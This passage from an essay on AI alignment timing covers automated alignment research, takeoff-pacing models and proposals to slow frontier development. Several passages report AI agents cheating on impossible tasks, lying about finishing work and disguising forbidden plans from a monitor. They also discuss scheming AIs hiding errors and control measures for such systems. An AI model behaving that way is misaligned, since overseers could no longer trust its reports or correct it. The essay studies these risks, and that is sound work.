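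Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They think automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage anything. Researchers can't safely test an advanced AI by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much the results reveal about the AI's behaviour when the stakes are real. People may be consistently wrong about this, and AI that they train to win their approval will learn to make the mistakes they don't notice.

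Some of those mistakes may be ones no human researcher would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being examined that it is in a test. Current models also misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29 percent of samples.

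Even correct research can mislead people who combine its results incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is safe, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI behaves. Suppose people initially think the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the risk that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.1 percent. If there is still a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers show nothing, the risk is about 5 percent, fifty times higher. A vast number of AI researchers with the same training could produce hundreds of such papers. The commenter's 80,000 person-years of work would then be worth much less than it appears.

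This argument also applies to some of the experimental research that Carlsmith wants to automate first. An agent that looks for bad behaviour in a model has to decide what to look for and how to interpret what it finds, and it may make mistakes that nobody notices. But Bowkis and colleagues don't show how common such mistakes would be, and their own research proposals include experiments much like Carlsmith's. Their argument is strongest against a company that treats a large quantity of automated research as proof of safety, and weaker against one that uses AI to find faults, since people can often confirm a fault once it has been pointed out.

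### Helpers that must be trustworthy first

Checking the research becomes even harder if the AIs doing it are scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of their own. Carlsmith points out that they could hide errors in their work or withhold their best ideas. Scientists have rarely had to judge research by colleagues who were trying to make the whole field fail. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next is safe. The plan only works if the first generation is not scheming, and people have to establish that themselves.

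Carlsmith sees three ways to get alignment research from AI despite the risk of scheming. The AI might not scheme, which he finds plausible if it resembles today's models. Developers might detect scheming and remove it. Or they might get useful work out of a scheming AI by checking everything it produces and preventing it from doing anything else dangerous. He finds this last option frightening and would use it only to learn how to prevent scheming in later systems. This option also suits experiments much better than conceptual research, because people can repeat an experiment without trusting whoever proposed it.

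The August study gives some idea of what the checking involves. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents disguised a forbidden plan or built training data that imitated the benchmarks. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Later models may not do this.

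Establishing trust uses up part of the takeoff. In the illustration, suppose that developers spend the first four months of the year confirming that their AI researchers are safe to use, while people continue alignment research at today's pace. The AI then has eight months for the remaining work, and *a* has to be at least 7 instead of 5. If the checks take ten months, *a* has to be at least 25. A company under pressure could skip the checks, but it would then be relying on research it had no good reason to trust.

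### Competition for chips

Alignment and capability research both need chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments. OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the share of computing power it had been promised, so a company's stated plans are a poor guide to what alignment will get. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments. But this could change, for instance if preventing scheming required researchers to try different ways of training a large model from scratch.

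The agents in the August study could try about 150 methods for a fault because each one took only half an hour to train. With five agents working in parallel, the training took 15 hours in total. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that harder faults may appear only when an AI has been working for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. If each attempt took three days, five agents would need 90 days to try the same 150 methods. More chips would save only some of that time, because the agents learn from each round before they start the next. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict which experiments will work, so that the agents can skip most of the others. Without something like that, they think alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

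A company can improve the ratio by moving chips from capability research to alignment research. In the illustration with *a* = 4, the alignment work takes 1.25 years but the takeoff lasts only one. Suppose the company moves a fifth of its capability research chips to alignment, and capability research slows in proportion. Then *c* falls from 10 to 8 and the takeoff lasts 1.25 years, which is just long enough even if the extra chips don't speed up alignment research. If they do, the alignment work finishes before the takeoff ends.

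## Calculating the comparison when developers can slow down

A company that moves chips out of capability research makes its own takeoff longer, so the length of a takeoff is partly a choice. In the second half of 2026, several prominent people urged AI companies and governments to slow down. Slowing down solves the problem of time only if the delay is long enough and researchers learn enough during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is the most explicit attempt to calculate how long a delay is enough.

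### Proposals for pacing

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four rules that the American government could impose on the leading AI companies. The figures in the table are examples from that paper.

| Rule | What companies would have to do | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their best models, for instance by using all their chips to serve customers | Companies could prepare training data for later and find cheaper ways to run their models |
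| Minimum shares | Spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide which work counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors | Companies would put pressure on the assessors |

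The group would start with the pause, which is the easiest to enforce, and work towards the risk limit, which it thinks would be best if the assessors were competent. Under a risk limit, a company could keep developing AI whenever it had good evidence of safety. Under the minimum shares, companies would have to publish their safety research, because regulators can't easily distinguish it from capability research. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be giving its discoveries to its competitors.

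Dario Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. According to Gan, he argued that slower capability gains could allow a year or two more for alignment, interpretability and testing. That month, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI also said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

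Paul Christiano would probably start slowing AI development now. In lectures he and Wiblin published in November 2026, he argued that developers should slow down until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* reports that Irving, another safety researcher, also wants to slow down now and thinks fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders might be able to slow development substantially.

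IFP, an American think tank, proposes a conditional slowdown. Regulators would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, regulators would give it incentives to move resources into safety research or serving customers. This avoids slowing down for no reason, but it works only if somebody notices in time that a company has crossed a threshold, and outsiders might find out a year late, as with Anthropic's faster pace.

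The most ambitious proposals call for an international halt. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Alignment researchers would have five years to work with expert-level AI before anyone built anything stronger. Life would still change faster during this slowdown than in any earlier period of history, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

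### How much time a slowdown could buy

A country can slow down alone only until its rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and algorithms and would have no new ones to learn from. On these estimates, the United States could gain about one year by itself. Amodei's second year would probably require China to slow down too.

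Theft could end the lead much sooner. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so a rival could obtain the best model soon after its developer does. Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano therefore wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during the takeoff, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The AI Futures Project adds that a country that slowed down while improving its security might end up with a larger lead.

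Computing power also accumulates during a pause. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, it has sixteen times as much after two years. The AI Futures Project warns that this accumulated computing power could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. The pause would then have lengthened the period before takeoff but shortened the takeoff itself.

For reasons like these, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for trying hard to gain the ability to restrain AI, but accepts that some ways of using that ability may do more harm than good. It also says that even limited or temporary restraint could help significantly. How much a limited delay helps depends on how much safety research can achieve in that time.

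### Gan's model of a takeoff

Gan reduces the problem to one company that must obey two limits. The first, which he calls the ceiling, caps the monthly risk of catastrophe. The second allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. He asks whether the company can learn enough about safety to obey both.

His takeoff runs from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI and lasts 18 months at full speed. He measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 50 percent of that power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Better models also speed up research, so capability takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only three more to reach 1.

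Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which starts at zero when the takeoff begins. *S* lowers the hazard, the monthly rate at which people could irreversibly lose control of AI if they haven't already lost it:

**hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)**

Each time *S* rises by 0.69, the hazard halves. When *S* is 1, the hazard is 37 percent of what it would have been without the new knowledge, and when *S* is 3, it is 5 percent. This knowledge lowers the hazard for every later model as well as the current one.

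The danger of running a model builds up with each month of use, while the danger of advancing depends only on how far capability rises, however long that takes. Slowing down gives the company more time to learn before it builds each new model, but it also adds to the danger of running each model, because each is in use for longer.

Gan finds the total risk by adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff. If the sum is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). He assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so *H* is about 1.39. Three-quarters of this hazard comes in the last three months, when capability passes through the upper half of its range.

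### How long safety research takes

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month, which, if held steady, would mean a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe each month. If three companies shared the risk equally, each would account for about 1.6 percent, which is close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent.

Without any new safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. *S* must therefore reach the natural logarithm of 57, about 4.05. The table shows how long that takes under Gan's formula.

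| Share of computing power spent on safety | Growth of *S* per month | Months until *S* reaches 4.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the usual share) | 0.086 | 47 |
| 25% | 0.139 | 29 |
| 50% | 0.179 | 23 |
| 100% | 0.236 | 17.2 |

The company has the 18-month takeoff plus 12 months of permitted delay, or 30 months in total. If it spent its usual 5 percent on safety, it would need about 47 months and finish 17 months late. Spending everything on safety would cut the time needed to 17.2 months.

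Using twenty times as much computing power for safety makes the research only 2.7 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of the usual progress needs no dedicated computing power, because the company makes it by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the progress from that half. These assumptions have much the same effect as serial time, because the total can't fall below 17.2 months however much computing power the company devotes to safety.

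But a company that spent everything on safety would never build the final model, so 17.2 months is only a minimum. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would double to 34 months, more than the 30 available. If it were less than 0.57 times as productive (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy could obey both limits. Changing when to pause or the order of the research wouldn't help, because even the fastest possible learning would take too long.

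A shorter permitted delay raises the cut-off. With eight months of delay, the company has 26 months and research must be at least 0.66 times as productive as assumed. With four months of delay it must be at least 0.78 times as productive, and with no delay at least 0.95 times. If the company has a larger lead, someone can therefore be more pessimistic about safety research and still expect pacing to work.

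### Learning first, then resuming development

Gan's main plan comes close to this minimum. For 12 months the company stops developing stronger models and spends all its computing power on safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the other seven-eighths on safety research. Every level of capability arrives exactly a year late, the longest delay allowed.

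The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, *S* reaches 1.96 after the first year and 4.74 by the end. It has to reach 4.74 because the company is still advancing at full speed when it reaches the final model, which doubles the hazard. The chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is then 8 percent. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor shown that none exists.

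If the company went back to its usual safety share after the first year and spent the remaining computing power on customers, it would meet the ceiling only if research were 1.08 times as productive as assumed. Under Gan's assumptions, a pause alone is therefore not enough, and the company has to keep up a much larger safety effort while it builds stronger models.

Most of the loss falls on customers. Under the main plan, they receive no AI services for 30 months. By Gan's measure, they lose all the value of the first two years of services but only 13 percent of the value of five years, because services become far more valuable once the final model exists. He assumes that computing power keeps doubling throughout, but a real company with no customers for two and a half years would need another way to pay for its chips.

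If a regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, it could choose a plan under which customers lose less. The company would spend 7.5 months on safety alone, then devote 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose about half the value of two years of services, or 4.1 percent of the value of five years. The chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent at the assumed productivity, four times as high as under the main plan, because this plan only just meets the ceiling. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore be valuable even if it didn't change whether pacing is possible.

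### When to slow down, and by which rule

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when the risk is highest and better AI can help more with alignment. In Gan's calculation, an early pause works better, because knowledge gained early makes more of the takeoff safer and the first model is fairly safe to run while people learn. If the company pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its computing power from capabilities to safety, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. By the last month of the takeoff, a pause for safety research adds more risk than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

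This result depends on the assumptions that safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff and that its findings keep their full value for stronger models. If productivity instead triples during the takeoff and half the knowledge fades, the best time to pause is about nine months in, but waiting until then only reduces the final risk from 30 to 27 percent. If productivity triples but the knowledge doesn't fade, pausing at the start is still best. The AI Futures Project's case for waiting is therefore much stronger if fixes from weak systems carry over badly to strong ones.

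Gan also compares rules that each delay the takeoff by up to 12 months. For the last column of the table, he adjusts the dangers so that the risk at full speed remains 75 percent.

| Rule | Risk if research is as productive as assumed | Risk if it is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% |
| Pause with capability computing power moved to safety | 20% | 54% |
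| Pause with all research computing power moved to customers | 63% | 69% |
| Risk limit | 65% | over 99% |
| Older models only | 68% | 87% |

The rules that move computing power into safety research early do best. The risk limit does badly because, in this comparison, the company slows down only when it reaches the limit, and then spends many more months running models that are already dangerous. A company could obey the same kind of limit by doing safety research earlier, so the result is evidence against slowing down late rather than against risk limits in general. Restricting researchers to older models has a similar problem because it mostly slows the end of the takeoff.

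If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. In that case, the minimum shares raise it by about five percentage points, because the company runs each dangerous model for longer. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by almost five points, because computing power accumulates during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. The AI Futures Project fears this rapid catch-up, which helps here only because Gan assumes that fast advances are no more dangerous than slow ones of the same size. If sudden jumps are harder to control, the same pause could increase the risk.

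A company could also devote more computing power to safety research without slowing down. In his paper on where that computing power should come from, Gan takes it from customers, mostly early in the takeoff, and leaves capability research alone. With a moderate limit on how much customers lose, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. That is a large improvement for a company with no lead to give up, but most of the risk remains.

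### Rivals and agreements

The main model represents a rival only through the 12-month limit, so nobody in it reacts to what the company does. Gan adds competition between companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Each company gains from finishing first but doesn't count the harm to its competitors, which a catastrophe would also destroy. In his example, three racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months. If they all followed the rule that was best for them jointly, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

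One company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. If every company had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety but could still race, the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company has as much reason to hurry as before.

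A 69-month takeoff would also require foreign rivals to slow down. In his paper on agreements between countries, Gan assumes that a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. The country behind makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes. But if both countries pause while their computing power grows, either could secretly resume and advance faster than before. After a two-year pause, the country behind could catch up in 5.7 months.

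Each country therefore has less and less time to notice cheating and respond, and has to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months. If they also commit to matching amounts of safety research that each can verify, it lasts 25.5 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts 31.8 months. Plan A needs a pause of 60 months. On Gan's assumptions, a pause that long would take much cheaper monitoring, a faster response to cheating or other changes that make cheating less attractive, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible.

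### A takeoff twice as long

Gan's calculation for a slower takeoff suggests that time is not the main obstacle. If the takeoff took 36 months at full speed, the company would have 48 months in all with the permitted delay. At the usual safety share it would need about 66 months, so it would finish about 18 months late. With all its computing power on safety, it would need about 24 months.

The productivity cut-off falls only from 0.57 to 0.50, even though the company has 60 percent more time. The plan of learning first works at 0.59 times the assumed productivity, compared with 0.69 before. Under that plan, customers lose 43 percent of the value of five years of services because they receive nothing for the first four years.

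The improvement is small mainly because Gan assumes that the risk at full speed is still 75 percent, although the company now has twice as long to learn. For the risk to stay the same despite the extra knowledge, the models must start out more dangerous. He also lowers the ceiling, so the final model's hazard must fall about 250-fold instead of 57-fold. If it still had to fall only 57-fold, the cut-off would be 17.2 ÷ 48, or 0.36. The 36-month runs therefore show what follows if a slow takeoff is just as dangerous as a fast one, but they are not evidence that it is.

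### The judgments behind the numbers

The calculation starts from judgments by the AI Futures Project. "For the sake of example", the group imagined assessors who expected an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. They thought a risk limit could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group stressed that it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

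Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the 40 percent risk. He treats the risk limit as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate and computing power staying constant. A 40 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51, compared with 1.39 at full speed. The pause adds about 0.02, so the year of research must cut the hazard after the pause from 1.39 to 0.49, about 36 percent of its original size. To do that, *S* must grow by 0.086 a month.

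Nobody has measured that number, and a modest change in the judgment behind it can reverse the answer. If the group had guessed that the same year would reduce the risk to 60 percent instead of 40, and kept the same ceiling, the minimum research time under Gan's formulas would be more than 31 months, even with all computing power spent on safety. Only 30 months are available, so no policy would fit.

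The assumed risk also affects the result. Gan repeats the calculation with risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent at full speed and gets the same cut-offs, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. The next table instead keeps the ceiling at 0.0492 a month and leaves his other inputs unchanged. Its times are minimums because they include only the danger of running the final model.

| Risk at full speed | Required fall in the final model's hazard | Months with all computing power on safety | Months at the usual 5% |
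|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57-fold | 17 | 47 |
| 25% | 12-fold | 11 | 29 |
| 10% | 4.4-fold | 6 | 17 |
| 5% | 2.1-fold | 3 | 9 |

A ceiling of almost 5 percent a month is very loose for someone who expects a 10 percent risk over the whole takeoff. On that estimate, ordinary safety research during an 18-month takeoff is nearly enough to meet it. Each halving of the ceiling adds 2.9 months when all computing power goes to safety, and eight months at the usual share, so the answer depends partly on how much risk people will accept.

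Gan's most favourable assumption for pacing is that everything people learn from weak models protects them equally well from strong ones. If half of that knowledge is lost during the takeoff, the plan of learning first fails at the productivity Gan considers normal and works only if research is at least 1.07 times as productive. But Amodei argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, which is a reason for more optimism. If productivity triples during the takeoff and the knowledge keeps its value, the plan works even if research starts at 0.64 times the assumed productivity.

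The danger also ends when the takeoff ends. Gan assumes that top-expert-dominating AI, if people still control it, could help align its successors. If it couldn't, 30 months would be enough to get through the takeoff but might not be enough to solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense, which requires safe superintelligent agents.

The formula for *S* also assumes that safety research progresses steadily, so that every month adds some protection and the same amount of knowledge always removes the same fraction of the danger. Soares expects alignment to depend on concepts that may take decades to develop, in which case *S* might barely rise during a 30-month window, however much the company spent. Leike and Garriga-Alonso expect steady improvement from one model to the next, which is much closer to Gan's formula. To choose between these views, a regulator would need to know how much a month of safety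 research lowers the risk from later models. Gan concludes that measuring this is what would make it feasible to promise both safety and speed.

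## Whether research must start before the takeoff

Companies and funders have to decide when to pay for alignment research without knowing how long the takeoff or the research will take. If they wait to see how long the takeoff lasts, it will be too late to start before it. But they can work out in advance under what conditions an early start would change the outcome.

### Four combinations

An early start turns failure into success when

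**usable window < time needed ≤ usable window + head start**

Starting research before the takeoff changes the outcome only if solving alignment takes longer than the usable window but no longer than the window and the head start combined. If the work fits within the window, researchers who begin with the takeoff finish in time anyway. If it takes longer than the two combined, they finish late even if they begin early.

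| Takeoff | Time needed | Value of an early start |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | Unnecessary, because the work fits into the takeoff with years to spare |
| Long | Long | Helpful as a safety margin, and decisive if the work would otherwise finish slightly late |
| Short | Short | Helpful for the same reason, though a head start of a few months may be enough |
| Short | Long | Decisive, provided the head start is long enough to cover the gap |

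The head start required in the last row can be very long. If alignment contains the 25-year steps of Soares's toy model and the takeoff lasts two years, research has to begin 23 years before the takeoff.

Nobody knows how long the takeoff will last or how long solving alignment will take, but starting research too late would be worse than starting too early. Starting earlier than necessary would waste some money and researchers' time, while time lost by starting too late may be impossible to make up. This is a good reason to do some early research even if a short takeoff and a long time needed seem unlikely to occur together. It doesn't settle how much to do, because the same people and money could prepare for the takeoff in other ways.

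### An invented example

Suppose the takeoff lasts 2, 5 or 20 years, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and solving alignment takes 1, 5 or 20 years, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes the whole takeoff can be used for research. If the two lengths are independent, the nine combinations have the following probabilities.

| | Alignment needs 1 year | Alignment needs 5 years | Alignment needs 20 years |
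|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff of 2 years | 0.10, in time | 0.20, 3 years late | 0.20, 18 years late |
| Takeoff of 5 years | 0.06, in time | 0.12, just in time | 0.12, 15 years late |
| Takeoff of 20 years | 0.04, in time | 0.08, in time | 0.08, just in time |

If alignment research starts only when the takeoff does, it finishes in time with a probability of 0.48. Five years of research before the takeoff would raise the probability to 0.68, if it were as productive as later research. The whole gain comes from the case in which the takeoff lasts two years and the problem takes five years to solve. In the other late cases, the research finishes at least 15 years too late, so five years of early work isn't enough.

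If a year of early work is worth only half a year of later work, five years of early work replace two and a half years of later work. The five-year problem is then solved six months after the two-year takeoff ends, and the probability stays at 0.48. If early work were worth 60 percent as much as later work, the early start would close the three-year gap exactly and produce the full gain.

So early work helps only if it moves the finish from after the deadline to before it. The sudden jump at 60 percent comes from using three round numbers for each length. Suppose instead that the middle problem could take anything from two to eight years, with every length equally likely. The probability of finishing in time is then 0.42 without early work, 0.55 with five years of early work at half value, and 0.65 with five years at full value. Half-value work therefore brings more than half the benefit.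 A funder shouldn't dismiss early research for being inefficient unless the work is almost certain to finish well before the deadline or long after it.

The result also changes if the two lengths are related. The next table uses the round numbers again and links the lengths as closely as their probabilities allow.

| Relation between the lengths | No early work | Five years of full-value early work |
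|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Longer takeoffs go with longer alignment work | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Longer takeoffs go with shorter alignment work | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The chance of success without early work hardly changes, but the benefit of starting early is three times as large in the second row as in the third. In the second row, long takeoffs go with long alignment work, so most two-year takeoffs are paired with alignment work that takes five years, which an early start can allow to finish in time. The third row reverses the pairing, so most two-year takeoffs come with 20 years of work, too much to finish in time even with an early start.

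A slower takeoff could come with slower alignment research or with AI that is easier to control. If all research contains steps that nobody can hurry, both capability research and alignment research will take longer. But *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, argues that a fast takeoff makes AI harder to control. The most promising control methods use weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones, and they work less well if capabilities rise quickly.

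The head start may be related to the length of the takeoff too. Forethought expects slower takeoffs if advanced AI arrives later. If each improvement in AI is difficult, both the wait for the takeoff and the takeoff itself will be long. AI will also probably automate software research, the fastest source of improvement, before it automates the design and production of chips. Short takeoffs would then tend to come soon and leave little time to prepare. If two-year takeoffs in the example allow only one year of early work, the probability falls back to 0.48, even if longer takeoffs allow five.

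### Reasons to wait

Researchers who start later know more about what they are trying to fix. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described early researchers as nearsighted. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that another danger mattered more, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. If early work has a tenth of the value of later work, five years of it raises the chance of success in the smoother example only from 0.42 to 0.45.

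Ord still saw value in starting some work early. He thought that changing a field's direction, improving its skills and organisations, and recruiting more people were all worth more the sooner they happened. An hour spent on recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work, since the recruits would recruit others. Money, influence and skilled supporters also remain useful if the most important problem turns out to be different from the one people expected. He therefore recommended about a decade of this preparation, with research on specific risks coming mostly in the decades after it.

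That advice depended on the forecasts of the time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave AI of roughly human level an even chance of arriving by 2040, so he expected to have 25 years or more. His decade of preparation ended in 2024, and the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers slow down substantially. Ord's reasoning therefore supports doing much more of the specific research now, because nearsightedness is a much smaller problem when such AI is expected within a few years.

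Shorter forecasts also weaken the case for building up resources first. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which funds a good deal of AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At 25 percent, its resources would grow ninefold in ten years but only by about half in two years. Savings can also be lost. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which concludes that funders should probably spend more now, named the FTX Foundation among the philanthropic organisations that mattered most. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022.

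A more recent reason to wait is that tools are improving. A spacecraft launched towards another star in 2040 might overtake one launched in 2025, because it will have faster engines. One safety researcher applied this comparison to the papers they had helped to write in 2024 and judged that half were mistimed. One had tested attacks on models that were soon out of date, and the same work would have taken less effort and been more relevant in 2026. The researcher suggested assuming that the coding time for a project halves every year, then asking why the project has to start now.

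Unlike a spacecraft, however, a research project can adopt better tools along the way. Consider a project that consists entirely of coding and would take four years with today's tools. If the tools double the speed of the work each year, a team that starts now and upgrades continually finishes in about 23 months. A team that waits a year finishes after about 27 months but works for only 15 of them. Waiting saves eight months of labour but delays completion by four months. That is worthwhile if researchers are scarce and the deadline is distant, but not if the takeoff is about to end.

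### The larger effort that comes later

There may also be far more researchers later. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that this depends on the speed of takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it have to do most of the alignment research. In a slow one, weaker systems cause alignment problems of their own, and companies hire many people to solve them.

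On this view, people who start early in a slow takeoff should look for the parts of the problem that the later workforce will neglect. This reasoning changed how Shlegeris saw several well-known alignment proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their answers. He thought companies would use simple versions of these methods anyway, so the early researchers' main contribution had been to work out how much the methods could achieve.

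One reader of his argument doubted that the later workforce would notice the problems that matter, because companies that want satisfied customers train away only the faults that customers see. Another imagined the developers of a self-driving car making a thousand small corrections that would be useless for a different kind of AI. Shlegeris replied that people had noticed when social media feeds chased clicks in ways they disliked, and that they would probably notice slightly misaligned AI too. This is plausible for systems that people use every day, but everyday use would reveal little about faults that appear only when a system could take control. If those faults are the main danger, the later effort could be very large and still leave most of the important work to people who started early.

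### Reasons to start early

The most direct argument for starting early is that the research may require a long chain of dependent steps, so more money later can't make up for lost years. Ord accepted this argument but was less sure of it than of his others. The business examples he knew suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead, far less than Soares's 25. Business projects mostly apply existing ideas, so they are a poor guide to research that depends on new concepts, though they may be a good guide to turning a known method into a product.

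Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made another argument, which doesn't depend on chains. Many people will be able to work on dangers that come late, but only those alive and working now can prepare for dangers that come soon. He compared research that would help if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years with research that would help if it arrived 20 to 70 years later. His model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much if the total will be 100 years of work as if it will be 1,000.

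Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave him estimates for each part of the comparison. Their median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. So

**value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for late AI = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3**

Work for the less likely case was about three times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which early work attracts more work later, so effort grows exponentially. The value of further work then depends on how much work each problem has already received, rather than on the date of the deadline. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much. This makes work for early AI 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work for late AI, so work for late AI was about one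 and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two results.

The estimates varied so much that the first model gives a ratio of about 0.1 with the lowest figures and about 150 with the highest. The chance of early AI, which lowered both results, has clearly changed since 2015. His early period ends in 2035, and several groups now expect very advanced AI before then. If early and late AI are equally likely and the other medians still hold, the ratios become 15 and 3, so both models favour work for early AI. But those medians are more than a decade old, and the amount of work on each problem has certainly changed.

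Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect such work for a social reason too. If AI has a 1 percent chance of coming soon, people who prepare for it will look foolish in 99 cases out of 100. Few want to spend twenty years on something that will probably seem a waste of time afterwards, even if it was a sensible precaution.

New researchers also need years of training, so anyone who hopes to be an expert when the takeoff starts must begin well before it. This argument weakens as the takeoff approaches. If AI can do alignment research by itself next year, a student who starts training today will probably be too late to contribute. Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately probably have the most influence if AI comes soon, while donors can do more if it comes somewhat later, when there are more projects to support.

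### Choosing a route to advanced AI

Byrnes gives a reason to start early even if the alignment work itself would be quick. He counted about a dozen research programmes that might lead to artificial general intelligence. If more than one of them could succeed, people could find out which is most likely to produce AI they can align, then speed it up or hold the others back.

Alignment researchers can redirect AI research only while all the programmes are immature. A programme that still needs decades of work and many new ideas is much easier to redirect than a nearly complete one. Once somebody has published the code for a nearly complete and very powerful system, nobody can stop others from using and improving it. Byrnes thinks a ban, if possible at all, would also require people to begin working for it long before anyone could build the AI it would prohibit. Alignment researchers would therefore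 have to compare the programmes, and persuade other experts with clear arguments, well before a takeoff.

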